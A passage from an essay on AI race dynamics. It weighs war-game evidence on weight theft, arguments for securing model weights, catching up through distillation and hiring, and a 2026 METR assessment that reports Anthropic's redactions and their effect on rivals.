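War games suggest that countries would not simply accept being copied either. In the games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), stealing weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who ran the games, consider such theft one of the most likely triggers for war late in an AI race. But players may take risks that real governments would not, so the games are better evidence that theft is tempting than that it would lead to war.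 *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the risk of theft to argue against racing to superintelligence at all. A country could spend heavily on a lead and a rival could steal part of it cheaply, as Soviet spies did when they got key information from the Manhattan Project.

The open routes weaken the arguments on both sides. Securing weights is a less effective way to keep the number of frontier developers small if rivals can get within months of the leader by hiring, reading published research and distilling models. Secure weights alone also would not give the winner a lasting monopoly, so they add less to the prize than *Hot Take* supposes. If rivals would catch up in about six months anyway, perfect security extends the lead from almost nothing to six months. That may be enough to sell a great deal of software, but it is enough to dominate other countries only if AI is advancing extremely fast.

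Both arguments regain much of their force when the leader keeps its best model to itself, because rivals then cannot distil it and can learn little about how good it is. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They may well slow those developers down, but they also leave them unsure how far ahead Anthropic is, and Habryka feared that this uncertainty would make rivals race harder.
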